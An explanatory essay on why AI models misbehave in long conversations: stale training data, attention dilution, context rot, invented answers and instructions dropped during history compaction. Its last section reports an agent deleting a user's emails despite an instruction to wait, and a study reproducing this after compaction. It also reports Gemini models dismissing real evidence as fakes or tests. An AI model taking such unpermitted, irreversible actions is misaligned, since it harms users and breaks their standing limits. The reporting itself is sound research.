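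## Missing training examples of recent events and long conversations

Suppose a concert hall changed its name after the model's training data ended. At turn 8, the model uses the old name in a draft email. The user corrects it, and the next few drafts are right. At turn 50, the model writes the title page of a concert programme and uses the old name again. The right name is in the conversation, but the model was trained on years of text with the old name and none with the new one.

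Long conversations may also be missing from the training data. If a model was trained mostly on short exchanges, it was given few examples of how to keep applying a correction over forty turns.

### Stated cutoffs and real coverage

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date at which its training data ends. Coverage of events shortly before that date is often thin, probably because people go on writing about an event for years. Anthropic gives two dates for some models. Its *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of Claude Haiku 4.5's training data, while its specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists February 2025 as the date up to which Haiku's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026.

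The difference can be much larger than five months. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well models predicted each version. They called the date of the version a model predicted best its effective cutoff. The training data of one model, RedPajama, included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet the model was best at predicting versions from mid-2019.

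Cheng and colleagues found the reason in the training data, where more than 80 percent of the Wikipedia articles were versions from before 2023. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and even its 2023 collections contain article versions from as early as 2016. Software for removing duplicates missed many of these older versions because they differed slightly, for example in footnote numbers. The newest version usually appeared only once. Models trained on another dataset, the Pile, had an effective cutoff that matched the date of its Wikipedia copy, March 2020, because the Pile gives that copy triple weight by repeating it. A model trained on the Pile without these repeats had an earlier effective cutoff.

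Newer measurements test what models can answer. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, such as the date of an actor's death. They then used an algorithm to find the points at which a model's scores dropped. Five of their results show how far the dates can differ:

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Measured drops |
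|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that models with two drops were trained in separate stages, with less data on the later period. But models from nine developers had their first drop on either 19 or 26 February 2023, and the developers are unlikely to have all ended a training stage that month. The cause may be something the models share, such as the test questions or the public web data. Abstention also accounts for part of the pattern. After its first drop, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 47 percent of the questions,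 up from 29 percent, and it may have been able to answer some of them correctly.

A model's coverage can also end at different times for different subjects. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on US inflation, share prices, interest rates and similar figures from 1999 to 2026. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on figures from after mid-2021, two and a half years before its stated cutoff, though it could still answer many news questions about 2022. GPT-5's knowledge of the figures ended in the third quarter of 2024, as OpenAI had stated. The exact quarter depends on where the researchers set their threshold, but Llama's gap of ten quarters is too large for that alone to explain.

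Training data can also lack information about much earlier periods. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) distinguish events after a model's cutoff from history with little online coverage, often because archives digitised the records late. An obscure nineteenth-century composer may be missing from the training data for this reason, and a later cutoff wouldn't help.

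### Returning to the old answer after a correction

After the correction at turn 8, the context contains the hall's new name, but the model's weights still favor the old one, and the request influences which name the model uses. If the user asks what the hall is called now, the correction is plainly relevant. If the user asks for a title page, the request doesn't mention the name, and the model may write the old one because it usually followed the hall's address in the training data. Compaction could also remove the correction, leaving the model with only the old name.

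*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a correction can change one kind of output but not another. The paper measures the year a model treats as current in two ways: by asking the model, and by giving it the start of a sentence, such as "In 2024 there", and comparing the probabilities of past-tense verbs like "was" with those of "is" and "will". The model's tacit current year is the first year for which "is" and "will" become more likely than the past tense.

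In 13 base models, the tacit year differed from the end of the pretraining data by about ten months on average. The stated year was much less settled before post-training. The base version of OLMo 2 7B gave different years for different prompts, averaging 2016, and assigned each a low probability. After the first step of post-training, the model answered 2023 to all ten prompts. The tacit year therefore seems to come from pretraining and the stated year from post-training.

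Putting a different year in the system prompt changed the stated year in 94.6 percent of cases and the tacit year in 1.7 percent. Further training on examples with altered years changed the tacit year to the target year in only one of eight models. Editing the weights directly could change either year, but an edit designed for one didn't change the other. A model whose prompt gives the year as 2026 may therefore state it correctly and still write about 2025 as the future.

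Qian and colleagues found a similar split in GPT-5, a much stronger model. They asked it to "predict" past figures and to indicate whether it already knew the outcome. It indicated that it did 39 percent of the time. When they told it to answer as if on a date before the outcome, that fell to 1 percent, but its accuracy only fell from 76 to 75 percent. For example, it indicated that it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then chose the exact figure, $55.51, from four options.

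Neither study followed a conversation over many turns, so they don't show how often models return to an old answer after a correction. The claim that models do this is an inference from the two results and the earlier finding that models often ignore context that conflicts with their pretraining.

### Models that dispute the date

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy told Google's Gemini 3 that the year was 2025, and the model replied that it was 2024. When he gave it news articles and images as proof, it called them AI-generated fakes and listed supposed signs of forgery. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he turned it on, the model accepted the date and apologised.

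The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, as Storyboard18 also reported. This explains its first reply, but not why it rejected the evidence. Other users saw similar behaviour when the right date was already in the context. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes Gemini 3 Pro working with search results from February 2026. In its reasoning, the model labelled real news as satire, a simulation or a test, though its final answers were nearly always sensible. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, the system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, and the model treated a factual newsletter as fiction set in the future. In a forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an earlier model explained the date away by suggesting that someone had set a computer's clock forward.

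One possible reason is that text written before 2025 mentions that year mostly in forecasts, plans and fiction. A model trained on this text may learn that documents dated 2025 describe imagined events, which would make the data misleading as well as incomplete.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team traced much of the confusion about dates to post-training. The team trained the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the openly published data for another model, Olmo 3, and varied the source of the answers. The confusion persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when they came from the Olmo data. Answers from two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.5, had a similar effect to the Olmo answers. Every version started from the same base model and lacked data from the same recent months, so the missing data alone can't have caused the confusion.

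The team then varied the answers to prompts that mention dates, which made up about 5 to 10 percent of the set. Using Gemini's answers for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the confusion, and swapping the two sources prevented it. But when the team deleted the date prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, the confusion hardly decreased. The remaining answers may contain milder forms of the same behaviour, which the model extends to dates. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that removing misleading examples is much less effective than replacing them with good ones.

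### Models that give the wrong name

Pretraining can teach a model little about its own identity, because most of the text is older than the model, but it can teach a great deal about earlier assistants. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models and found that 11 named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some models naming different developers in response to different prompts. In *STEMMA* (2026), most models that misidentified themselves named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Both studies used prompts designed to get past a model's usual behaviour, so wrong names are probably rarer in ordinary use.

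*Just Ask* suggests that models pick up these names because text from the leading developers' models dominates post-training data. Conversations that users have posted online could have the same effect, and counting wrong names can't distinguish between the two causes. Developers do train on model-written text. Anthropic, for example, lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, without naming the models.

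GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, gave its training cutoff as September 2021, the cutoff OpenAI stated for GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. In Pęzik and colleagues' tests, OpenChat 3.5 gave the same date, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave it as one of two answers. Most likely, all three models learned the date from GPT-3.5's replies or from text about those replies.

A model's mistakes about its identity are easier to correct than its mistakes about the date, because its identity stays the same and a developer can include it in post-training or the system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models correctly named their model family in 314 of 320 trials, while older models without reasoning were often confused. Reasoning may have helped, but the newer models had also gone through different post-training.

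### How rarely training covers long distances

To predict the next token, a model compares the current token with earlier ones, and in most current designs the calculation depends on the distance between them. In a text of *L* tokens, a distance of *d* occurs *L* − *d* times. With 2,048 tokens, that gives:

| Distance | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,047 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1,536 | 512 |
| 2,000 | 48 |
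| 2,047 | 1 |

In a text of 2,048 tokens, about a quarter of all pairs of tokens are at least 1,024 tokens apart, and about 6 percent are at least 1,536 apart. These shares are smaller in real training data because it includes shorter documents. A document of 500 tokens, for example, has no pair more than 499 tokens apart. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the shares were below 20 and 5 percent, respectively, in a large collection of web text and other documents.

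They tested whether this limits how far back a model can find information. They trained two small models from scratch, one on sequences of 2,048 tokens and the other on sequences of about 4,000. At regular intervals during training, they hid four six-digit numbers in a text and recorded the longest text in which the model could find at least two. The model trained on longer sequences reached 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed about a trillion. But both could handle 1,280 tokens once that distance had appeared about 100 billion times in training. How often a distance had appeared in training predicted a model's reach better than the total amount of training did.

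That is still a correlation, because practice at long distances grew along with training in general. The next experiment by An and colleagues is stronger evidence because it did not change the weights. Their method, STRING, replaces rare distances with common ones while the model is running. In a text of nine tokens, the last token is normally at distances 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the tokens in the text, including itself. STRING drops 6, 7 and 8 and relabels the row as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. It then adds a small constant to the first six labels so that the nearest tokens still count as nearest. In the main tests, it replaced the longest third of the distances.

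On the hidden-number test, the average score of seven models rose from 67.8 to 85.7 percent. Llama 3.1 8B went from 66 to 95.2 percent with texts of 128,000 tokens. These models could evidently use distant text better than they normally did, and unfamiliar distances were part of the reason they didn't. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 2 to 76 percent at finding the value for a given key in a long list, but its score for summarising long texts rose only from 26.9 to 27.6. Practice at long distances seems to matter most for finding exact details, such as a date from turn 3.

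Mohsin and colleagues later stated the argument mathematically. If a distance rarely contributes to a model's training errors, training barely adjusts how the model handles it.

By the same formula, a distance of 100,000 tokens occurs 900,000 times in a text of a million tokens. A developer with enough texts of that length could give a model plenty of practice at every distance found in an ordinary conversation, and only distances close to a million would remain rare. But An and colleagues noted in 2024 that good long texts were scarce, which had led researchers to generate artificial ones. The number of training texts near a million tokens long can't be inferred from a million-token context window, and Anthropic's summary of Sonnet 5.5's training data lists broad types of source but no lengths. Training for such large windows has probably reduced the problem An and colleagues found, but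 their experiments can't show by how much.

### Long texts and long conversations

A model trained on many long texts may still have seen few long conversations. A 300,000-token novel can have related passages that are far apart, but it has no user who asks at turn 5 to see every email and expects the assistant to remember at turn 60. A model would have to learn this mainly in post-training, from conversations in which an assistant still follows such a request many turns later.

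Long conversations may well be scarce in post-training data. They take more work to write and grade than single replies, partly because a grader has to check the last turn against everything before it. But the leading developers publish too little about their post-training data to confirm this, so users can only guess from a model's behaviour. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* fixed the errors that Gemini had found in a document and pasted in the new version, but Gemini still reported the same errors. The commenter suspected that training had rewarded single replies too heavily. That could explain the mistake, but the old document and Gemini's list of errors were also still in the context, and earlier replies can mislead a model however it was trained.

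A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same amount of text. One copy would get long conversations, and the other would get the same exchanges cut into short conversations. Researchers could then check which copy still followed an early instruction after 60 turns. Google DeepMind's work on dates shows that such comparisons are feasible. It also suggests that adding long conversations might not be enough, because in that work the content of the answers determined what the model learned. If the assistant in the added conversations stops following the user's rules by turn 40, the model could learn to do the same.

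## How information inside the context window gets overlooked

At turn 40 of the concert session, the conversation takes up only a small part of the window, and the user's request from turn 5, "show me every email before you send it", is still in the context. But the assistant might send an email without showing it first, because a model doesn't use everything in its context equally.

### Attention as weighted reading

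When a model predicts the next token, it draws on the earlier tokens through a calculation called attention. It gives each token a score for how relevant it seems at that point, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. A token with a score of *s* gets the weight

e^*s* / (the sum of e^score over all tokens)

The model takes in information from each token in proportion to its weight.

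Suppose one token in the user's request scores 10 points higher than each of *n* other tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + *n*), where e¹⁰ is about 22,000:

| Other tokens | Weight of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 |
| 1 million | 0.02 |

This effect is called attention dilution. The relevant token still scores 10 points higher than each of the others, but their combined weight exceeds its weight. To keep a weight of 0.69 among a million tokens, it would need a lead of 14.6 points, which a model could in principle learn to produce.

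A few tokens that score almost as high as the relevant one can reduce its weight as much as a lot of ordinary text does. If four of the 10,000 other tokens score only 1 point below the relevant one, each of them counts as much as about 8,100 ordinary tokens, and the relevant token's weight falls from 0.69 to 0.34.

Real models repeat this calculation in many layers, and each layer has many sets of scores, so a token that gets little weight in one set may get most of it in another. Irrelevant tokens don't all score the same. Scores also depend on distance, and training covers some distances better than others. Later tokens can pick up information from an earlier one and pass it on, and a model that reasons before it answers can copy a relevant sentence into its reasoning, closer to the answer. A weight of 0.02 therefore doesn't mean the model has a 2 percent chance of using the information.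 The simplified case suggests why long contexts might cause trouble, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Position in the context

*Lost in the Middle*, published by Liu and colleagues in 2023, made the problem widely known. They tested models on answering questions about a set of documents and on looking up values in a long list. According to Greyling's summary in *LLM Context Rot*, models did best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the context and considerably worse when it was in the middle. This was true even of models designed for long contexts.

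Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiments, Chroma hid one sentence, the "needle", in a long text of essays or research papers and asked a question that the sentence answered. Chroma tested eight text lengths and 11 needle positions. Performance fell as the text grew longer, but the needle's position made no notable difference.

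Chroma sells retrieval software, which finds relevant passages so that developers can send a model less text. Greyling points out that Chroma's business benefits from evidence against long contexts. Chroma has published its code, so others can check the results.

Position did matter in another of Chroma's experiments. The models had to copy a list that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. They were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the start. All the models became less accurate as the list grew, and some stopped copying. Qwen3-8B, given 5,000 words, once wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. The output grows with the input in this task, so early copying errors may have contributed to later ones.

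The effect of position therefore seems to depend on the task and the model. In *Lost in Decomposition*, Guo, Su and colleagues (2026) still describe "lost in the middle" as a problem. They found that common workarounds that split a document into parts help on some datasets but worsen results when the parts depend heavily on each other.

### Length without a search problem

A model might do worse with a long text because it can't find the relevant part. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether length still hurts performance when the model can find everything it needs. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, and put filler between them. In one task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three.

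In a separate test, the researchers asked the models to recite each problem exactly. When filler extended the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems without error, about as many as without filler. But its accuracy in solving the problems fell by 24.2 percent.

The essays used as filler in that test might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. In one example, the problem stated that x1 is 100, that x2 equals x1 and that x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the whole problem was still in the model's context. The model correctly calculated that x2 is 100, but contradicted this three steps later in the same reply by writing that it didn't have the value of x2.

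They also ran a stricter version in which they masked the filler, so that the models gave it no attention at all. These are the accuracy scores, in percent, with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| School maths problems | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
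| Writing code | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

Dilution can't explain these losses, because the filler tokens were masked and received no attention. But they still put 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question, and An and colleagues had shown that models handle distances badly when those distances are rare in training.

To remove that distance, Du and colleagues put the spaces before the evidence and the question directly after it, which also tested the effect of position. With the spaces between evidence and question, Llama's accuracy at adding variables fell by 48 points at 30,000 tokens. With the evidence next to the question, its accuracy fell by at most 20 points on any task. Moving the evidence helped a good deal but didn't restore the original accuracy. Distance can't explain the remaining loss, though the models could still give some attention to the spaces. Each version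 of the experiment rules out one cause but not the other, so "length alone" may cover two different problems.

Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces in the prompt, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still summed the variables perfectly. On the school maths problems, GPT-4o lost 7 points, while Gemini gained 6.2. A Claude model lost 67.6 of its 82.2 points on the multiple-choice questions. This result is so far out of line with the others that something besides length may have caused it.

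Du and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They had the model recite the relevant evidence, then gave it only that evidence and the question in a new, short prompt. On the school maths problems padded with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5 to 66.7 percent. The method works only if the model can find the evidence.

### Similar passages that compete

Long conversations often contain several versions of the same thing, such as three drafts of a budget or two dates for a rehearsal. Chroma tested how similar information interferes with the right answer, using the question "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" The text that answered it, called the needle, contained the classmate's advice to write every week. The researchers then added up to four distractors, sentences that resembled the needle but didn't answer the question. In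 one, the advice came from a professor, and in another, the writer had since changed their mind about it.

A single distractor reduced accuracy, and four reduced it further. Distractors did more harm in longer texts, and some misled the models more often than others. When the models failed, Claude models tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A user would see the missing answer as forgetting and the wrong answer as a contradiction, although the same difficulty caused both.

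A model's performance depends on how the surrounding text is organized as well as how long it is. All 18 models did better on average when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the essays and papers than when they kept the original order. Chroma had expected the needle to stand out more in a coherent essay, and has no explanation for the result.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

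A model finds a needle more easily when the question repeats the needle's words. An earlier benchmark, NoLiMa, avoids this overlap. One of its questions asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki, and 72.4 percent of NoLiMa's questions need outside knowledge of this kind. A wrong answer could therefore come from a gap in the model's knowledge rather than from the difference in wording.

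Chroma separated the two by writing eight needles for each question. All eight answered the question, but some were closer to its wording than others. The researchers measured similarity with software that converts sentences into lists of numbers and compares them. For the question about writing advice, the needles scored from 0.445 to 0.775, out of a maximum of 1. In short texts, the stronger models did well even with the least similar needles. As the texts grew longer, performance fell faster for the less similar ones. Each needle and its question stayed the same at every length, so the pairs themselves hadn't become harder.

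This could affect the request about emails. The wording of "send Anna an email" points back to turn 5, but if the user writes "let the performers know when to arrive", the assistant must recognise without that cue that the task also involves sending emails.

### Finding an answer in a chat history

Chroma also tested models on 306 questions from LongMemEval, which asks about earlier conversations between a user and an assistant. The models answered each question twice, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did better with the short version. Reasoning improved the scores on both versions but didn't close the gap.

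One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the user planting tomato saplings. The dates were in the full history, but Claude Sonnet 4 replied that they weren't. Such replies accounted for much of the gap in the Claude models. A model can therefore be inconsistent, answering a question correctly in a short conversation but not in a long one.

Models generally did best on questions about information the user had updated, such as a changed plan. This is mildly reassuring for users who correct an assistant, though the questions asked about the updated information directly.

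In a talk published as hamel.dev's *P6* (2025), Chroma's Kelly Hong said that Claude Sonnet 4 did best at copying repeated words and GPT-4.1 did best at finding "needles", which are facts planted in a long text. A good score on one long-context test is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

### Giving up during long searches

An agent's context grows as it works, and much of it records failed attempts. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied how this affects four open models with context windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The agents answered difficult questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents, with up to 100 rounds of searching and reading. Another model sorted the runs by whether they ended in a confident answer, an uncertain answer, giving up or running out of time.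 It agreed with human judges in 98.7 percent of the 300 cases they checked.

In short searches, the wrong answers were mostly confident. In longer searches, long before the context window was full, accuracy dropped sharply and the agents increasingly gave up or gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, GLM-4.7 ended 58.2 percent of its searches in one of these two ways and Qwen3.5 ended 53.4 percent. Failures often ended this way even on questions that the same model had answered correctly in four out of five tries.

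Searches also run long because they are going badly, so length may be a symptom of failure as well as a cause. To separate the two, Xia and colleagues scored each of GLM-4.7's searches by the share of steps that made no progress. Among searches of similar length, those with more fruitless steps were generally more likely to end with the model giving up or giving an uncertain wrong answer. Longer searches were also generally more likely to end this way than shorter ones with a similar share of fruitless steps. The difficulty of the questions could still explain both patterns.

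Changing the context gives stronger evidence. When the researchers told GLM-4.7 to keep searching, up to twice per question, its rate of inconclusive endings only fell from 58.2 to 57.8 percent. Replacing the history with a summary whenever it reached a set length had a much larger effect on Qwen3.5:

| Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp | Gave up or uncertain and wrong | No answer before the limit | Correct |
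|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 53.4% | 0% | 35.0% |
| Summary at 64,000 tokens | 20.2% | 16.0% | 45.0% |
| Summary at 32,000 tokens | 2.4% | 38.0% | 46.6% |

With a shorter context, the agent kept going and found more answers. But when it summarised at 32,000 tokens rather than 64,000, searches that had ended inconclusively mostly ran out of time instead, so many of the abandoned searches were probably not close to success. Xia and colleagues left out closed models, whose developers usually encrypt the reasoning, and caution that agents may fail differently in other work, such as programming.

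### Inventing facts that the documents don't contain

A model with a long context also has to detect when something isn't there. Roig (2026), of the company Kamiwaza AI, tested this on 35 open-weight models in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* The method comes from *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025). Software fills a database with invented people, properties and companies, then uses templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the database holds every fact, the software can generate questions about a tenant who appears in none of the documents, so any specific answer must be made up. Other questions ask for details that a document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease that doesn't mention pets.

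With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median model invented an answer to about a quarter of these questions, even at its best temperature setting. GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate, 1.19 percent, which rose to 3.19 percent at 128,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens, no model had a rate below 10 percent. This comparison overstates the effect of length, because GLM 4.5 wasn't among the 11 models tested at 200,000. But the rate rose in all 11 between the shortest and longest contexts, by a median of about 10 percentage points. Qwen3 Next, which had the lowest rate at 200,000 tokens, rose from 7.04 to 10.25 percent, while GLM 4.6 started at the same rate and rose to 69.53 percent.

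The longest collection in the 2025 version of the test also had more documents than the shortest (637 compared with 110), including more leases (60 compared with 10). More documents mean more names and figures that a model could mistake for the missing ones, so interference between similar items may account for part of the increase.

A model that is good at finding facts can still invent them. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 89.95 percent of the questions whose answers were in a single document, but invented answers to 53.04 percent of the questions that had no answer. A needle test in which every text contains an answer wouldn't reveal this weakness.

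### Scores of the newest models

Developers now often report results on MRCR v2, a test of interference in long conversations. In the eight-needle version, the conversation contains eight similar requests, such as for poems on the same subject, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a specified one, such as the third. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) shows why the tested length matters. GPT-5.2's results were almost perfect but stopped at 256,000 tokens, and the decline beyond that point became visible only when GPT-5.4 extended the window to a million.

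Public long-context results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 are scarce, so the closest comparison uses slightly older models. The scores below, in percent, all come from OpenAI. The blog CodingFleet reproduces those for the first four models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives those for the last two.

| Model | 128,000–256,000 tokens | 256,000–512,000 | 512,000–1 million |
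|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | – | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | – | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 81.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 91.5 | 73.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 100.0 | 96.3 |

Within a few months, the best score near a million tokens rose from about three quarters to almost full marks. Willison (2026) wrote in *GPT‑6 Astra* that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges" of long contexts. That seems right for finding one passage among close copies, and the result shows that a long context doesn't make such failures inevitable.

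Results for Claude come from a different test, GraphWalks, which fills the context with a network of linked items that the model must follow. Agentpedia quotes scores for tracing links outwards from a starting point. Mythos 5, which belongs to the same class of model as Claude Fable 5, scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1. But Chroma warns that a longer context in GraphWalks also means a larger network, which makes the task harder, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone.

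Anthropic states that Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks and improves its work with its own notes. Its context window holds one million tokens, so a task that long doesn't fit in it at once. The claim is therefore partly about how well the model uses notes, and is weaker evidence of how well it reads a full window.

The other weaknesses may have shrunk as well, but MRCR scores don't show whether they have. GPT-6 Astra might reproduce the third of eight poems perfectly and still invent a pet deposit. The experiments on wording, chat histories, abandoned searches and missing facts used models from 2025 or open-weight models from early 2026.

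### From finding a passage to following an instruction

In MRCR, the question tells the model which passage to look for, but an assistant has to apply a standing instruction without a reminder every time it is about to send an email. If it had an independent 4 percent chance of overlooking the instruction each time, it would have only a 44 percent chance of showing the user every one of 20 emails. A model with an excellent retrieval score could therefore still break the instruction in most long sessions.

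OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes a closely related failure, in which earlier models sometimes treated a new user message as a new goal and lost track of earlier constraints. OpenAI says Astra does this less often but gives no figures. A model could also drop a constraint because it misinterpreted the new message as replacing it.

Du and colleagues give an example of a small model contradicting itself within one reply, and the LongMemEval results show that extra history can change a model's answer. Neither experiment measured how often a model contradicts its own earlier answers as a conversation grows.

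Researchers could borrow Du and colleagues' design for a direct test. They would give a model an instruction, add different amounts and kinds of conversation, and count how often it broke the instruction. In a separate copy of each conversation, they would ask the model to repeat the instruction. If it could do so word for word but still broke the instruction, better retrieval wouldn't solve the problem.

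## Which instructions are lost when a long history is summarised

At turn 60 of the concert session, the software replaces the conversation with a summary. If the summary leaves out the request from turn 5, "show me every email before you send it", the assistant no longer has that instruction in its context and may email the performers without asking first.

### How a harness shortens the history

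The software around an agent, called its harness, gives the model its context and carries out its tool calls. As the context window fills up, the harness can drop old text. One setting of OpenAI's Assistants API keeps a fixed number of recent messages, and another removes messages from the middle. Both remove messages regardless of content, so a request from turn 5 disappears once the cut reaches it.

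Clearing old tool results does less damage than summarising the history. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested a version that keeps the newest 40,000 tokens of results and replaces older ones with a short placeholder. The user's messages stay, and the agent can reread files if needed. But this frees only the space taken by tool results, so a very long session needs a more drastic method.

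Most current agents replace a long history with a summary. When the context passes a set length, OpenAI's Codex sends the model the whole history with a fixed request to summarise it, then continues from the summary. Google's Gemini CLI works in much the same way, while Claude Code can first shorten large tool results. After the first summary, the model writes each new one from the previous summary and whatever has happened since. If one summary omits a rule, later ones will lack it too, unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file.

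Harnesses often keep the full transcript on disk and could summarise it again for every question. *Context Compaction Theory* estimates that, with Claude Fable 5, summarising a history of 800,000 tokens into 100,000 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes per question.

### What no summary can keep

Suppose two conversations are identical except that in one the user asked to see every email before it was sent. If both produce the same summary, the model receives the same text and gives the same probabilities to every possible next step, so it can't reliably follow the rule in one conversation without following it in the other. *KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to show that a summary that discards information can't be safe for every later question. A better model would face the same limit, because the difference is no longer in its context.

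*You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps tossing a coin and may later have to report any one of the results. A record of *n* tosses can take 2^*n* forms, while a summary of *B* bits can take at most 2^*B*. Once *n* is larger than *B*, at least two different records must share a summary, and the model will get some question about them wrong.

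The model also has to write the summary before it knows what the later questions will be. *Context Compaction Theory* compares this to a person who has seen the history sending a single message to another person, who will receive the question. The paper proves that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does.

The researchers then tested a real system on exact facts. They put 15,000 web addresses in the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and used Anthropic's compaction service to summarise them. They specified in the instructions that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long and described the list in general terms, for example by mentioning its many fake PayPal pages. In three runs of 200 yes-or-no questions, the model got 50 to 56 percent wrong,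 no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it got 2 percent wrong. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for this job, would get only about a third wrong in the same space as the summaries.

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) had Claude condense 2,000 invented drug measurements to about 3,000 characters, then asked it for 20 of the values. Claude gave eight correctly and reported that it no longer had the other twelve. The true loss was probably higher than 60 percent, because 20 questions is a small sample and keeping 40 percent of the facts would have meant fitting 800 of them into the summary at fewer than four characters each.

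Lack of space is rarely the reason a summary leaves out a rule. "Show me every email before you send it" is about ten tokens long, and twenty such rules would fit in a summary of a few hundred tokens.

### An agent that deleted emails without permission

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI alignment director at Meta, reported that her agent had started deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. The deletions reportedly began after compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an experiment around this incident.

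In one experiment, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was asked to go through a test inbox of 460 emails and suggest which to delete. The instruction included "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had a working delete tool that required no approval. Whenever the agent stopped, a script prompted it to continue. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software running the agent replaced the context with a summary.

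The researchers ran this 20 times up to the compaction, then continued each run five separate times, each with a different message such as "Continue." or "Go on.", for a total of 100 sessions. None of the messages gave permission to delete anything. In a second version, the first message after compaction also repeated the rule.

| | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
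| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule repeated | 13 of 100 |

Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule. Agents deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions (37 percent) that continued from a summary without the rule, and in two of the 25 (8 percent) that continued from a summary with it. These sessions aren't independent, because five of them continued from each summary. The figure of zero before compaction likewise comes from 20 runs, each counted five times.

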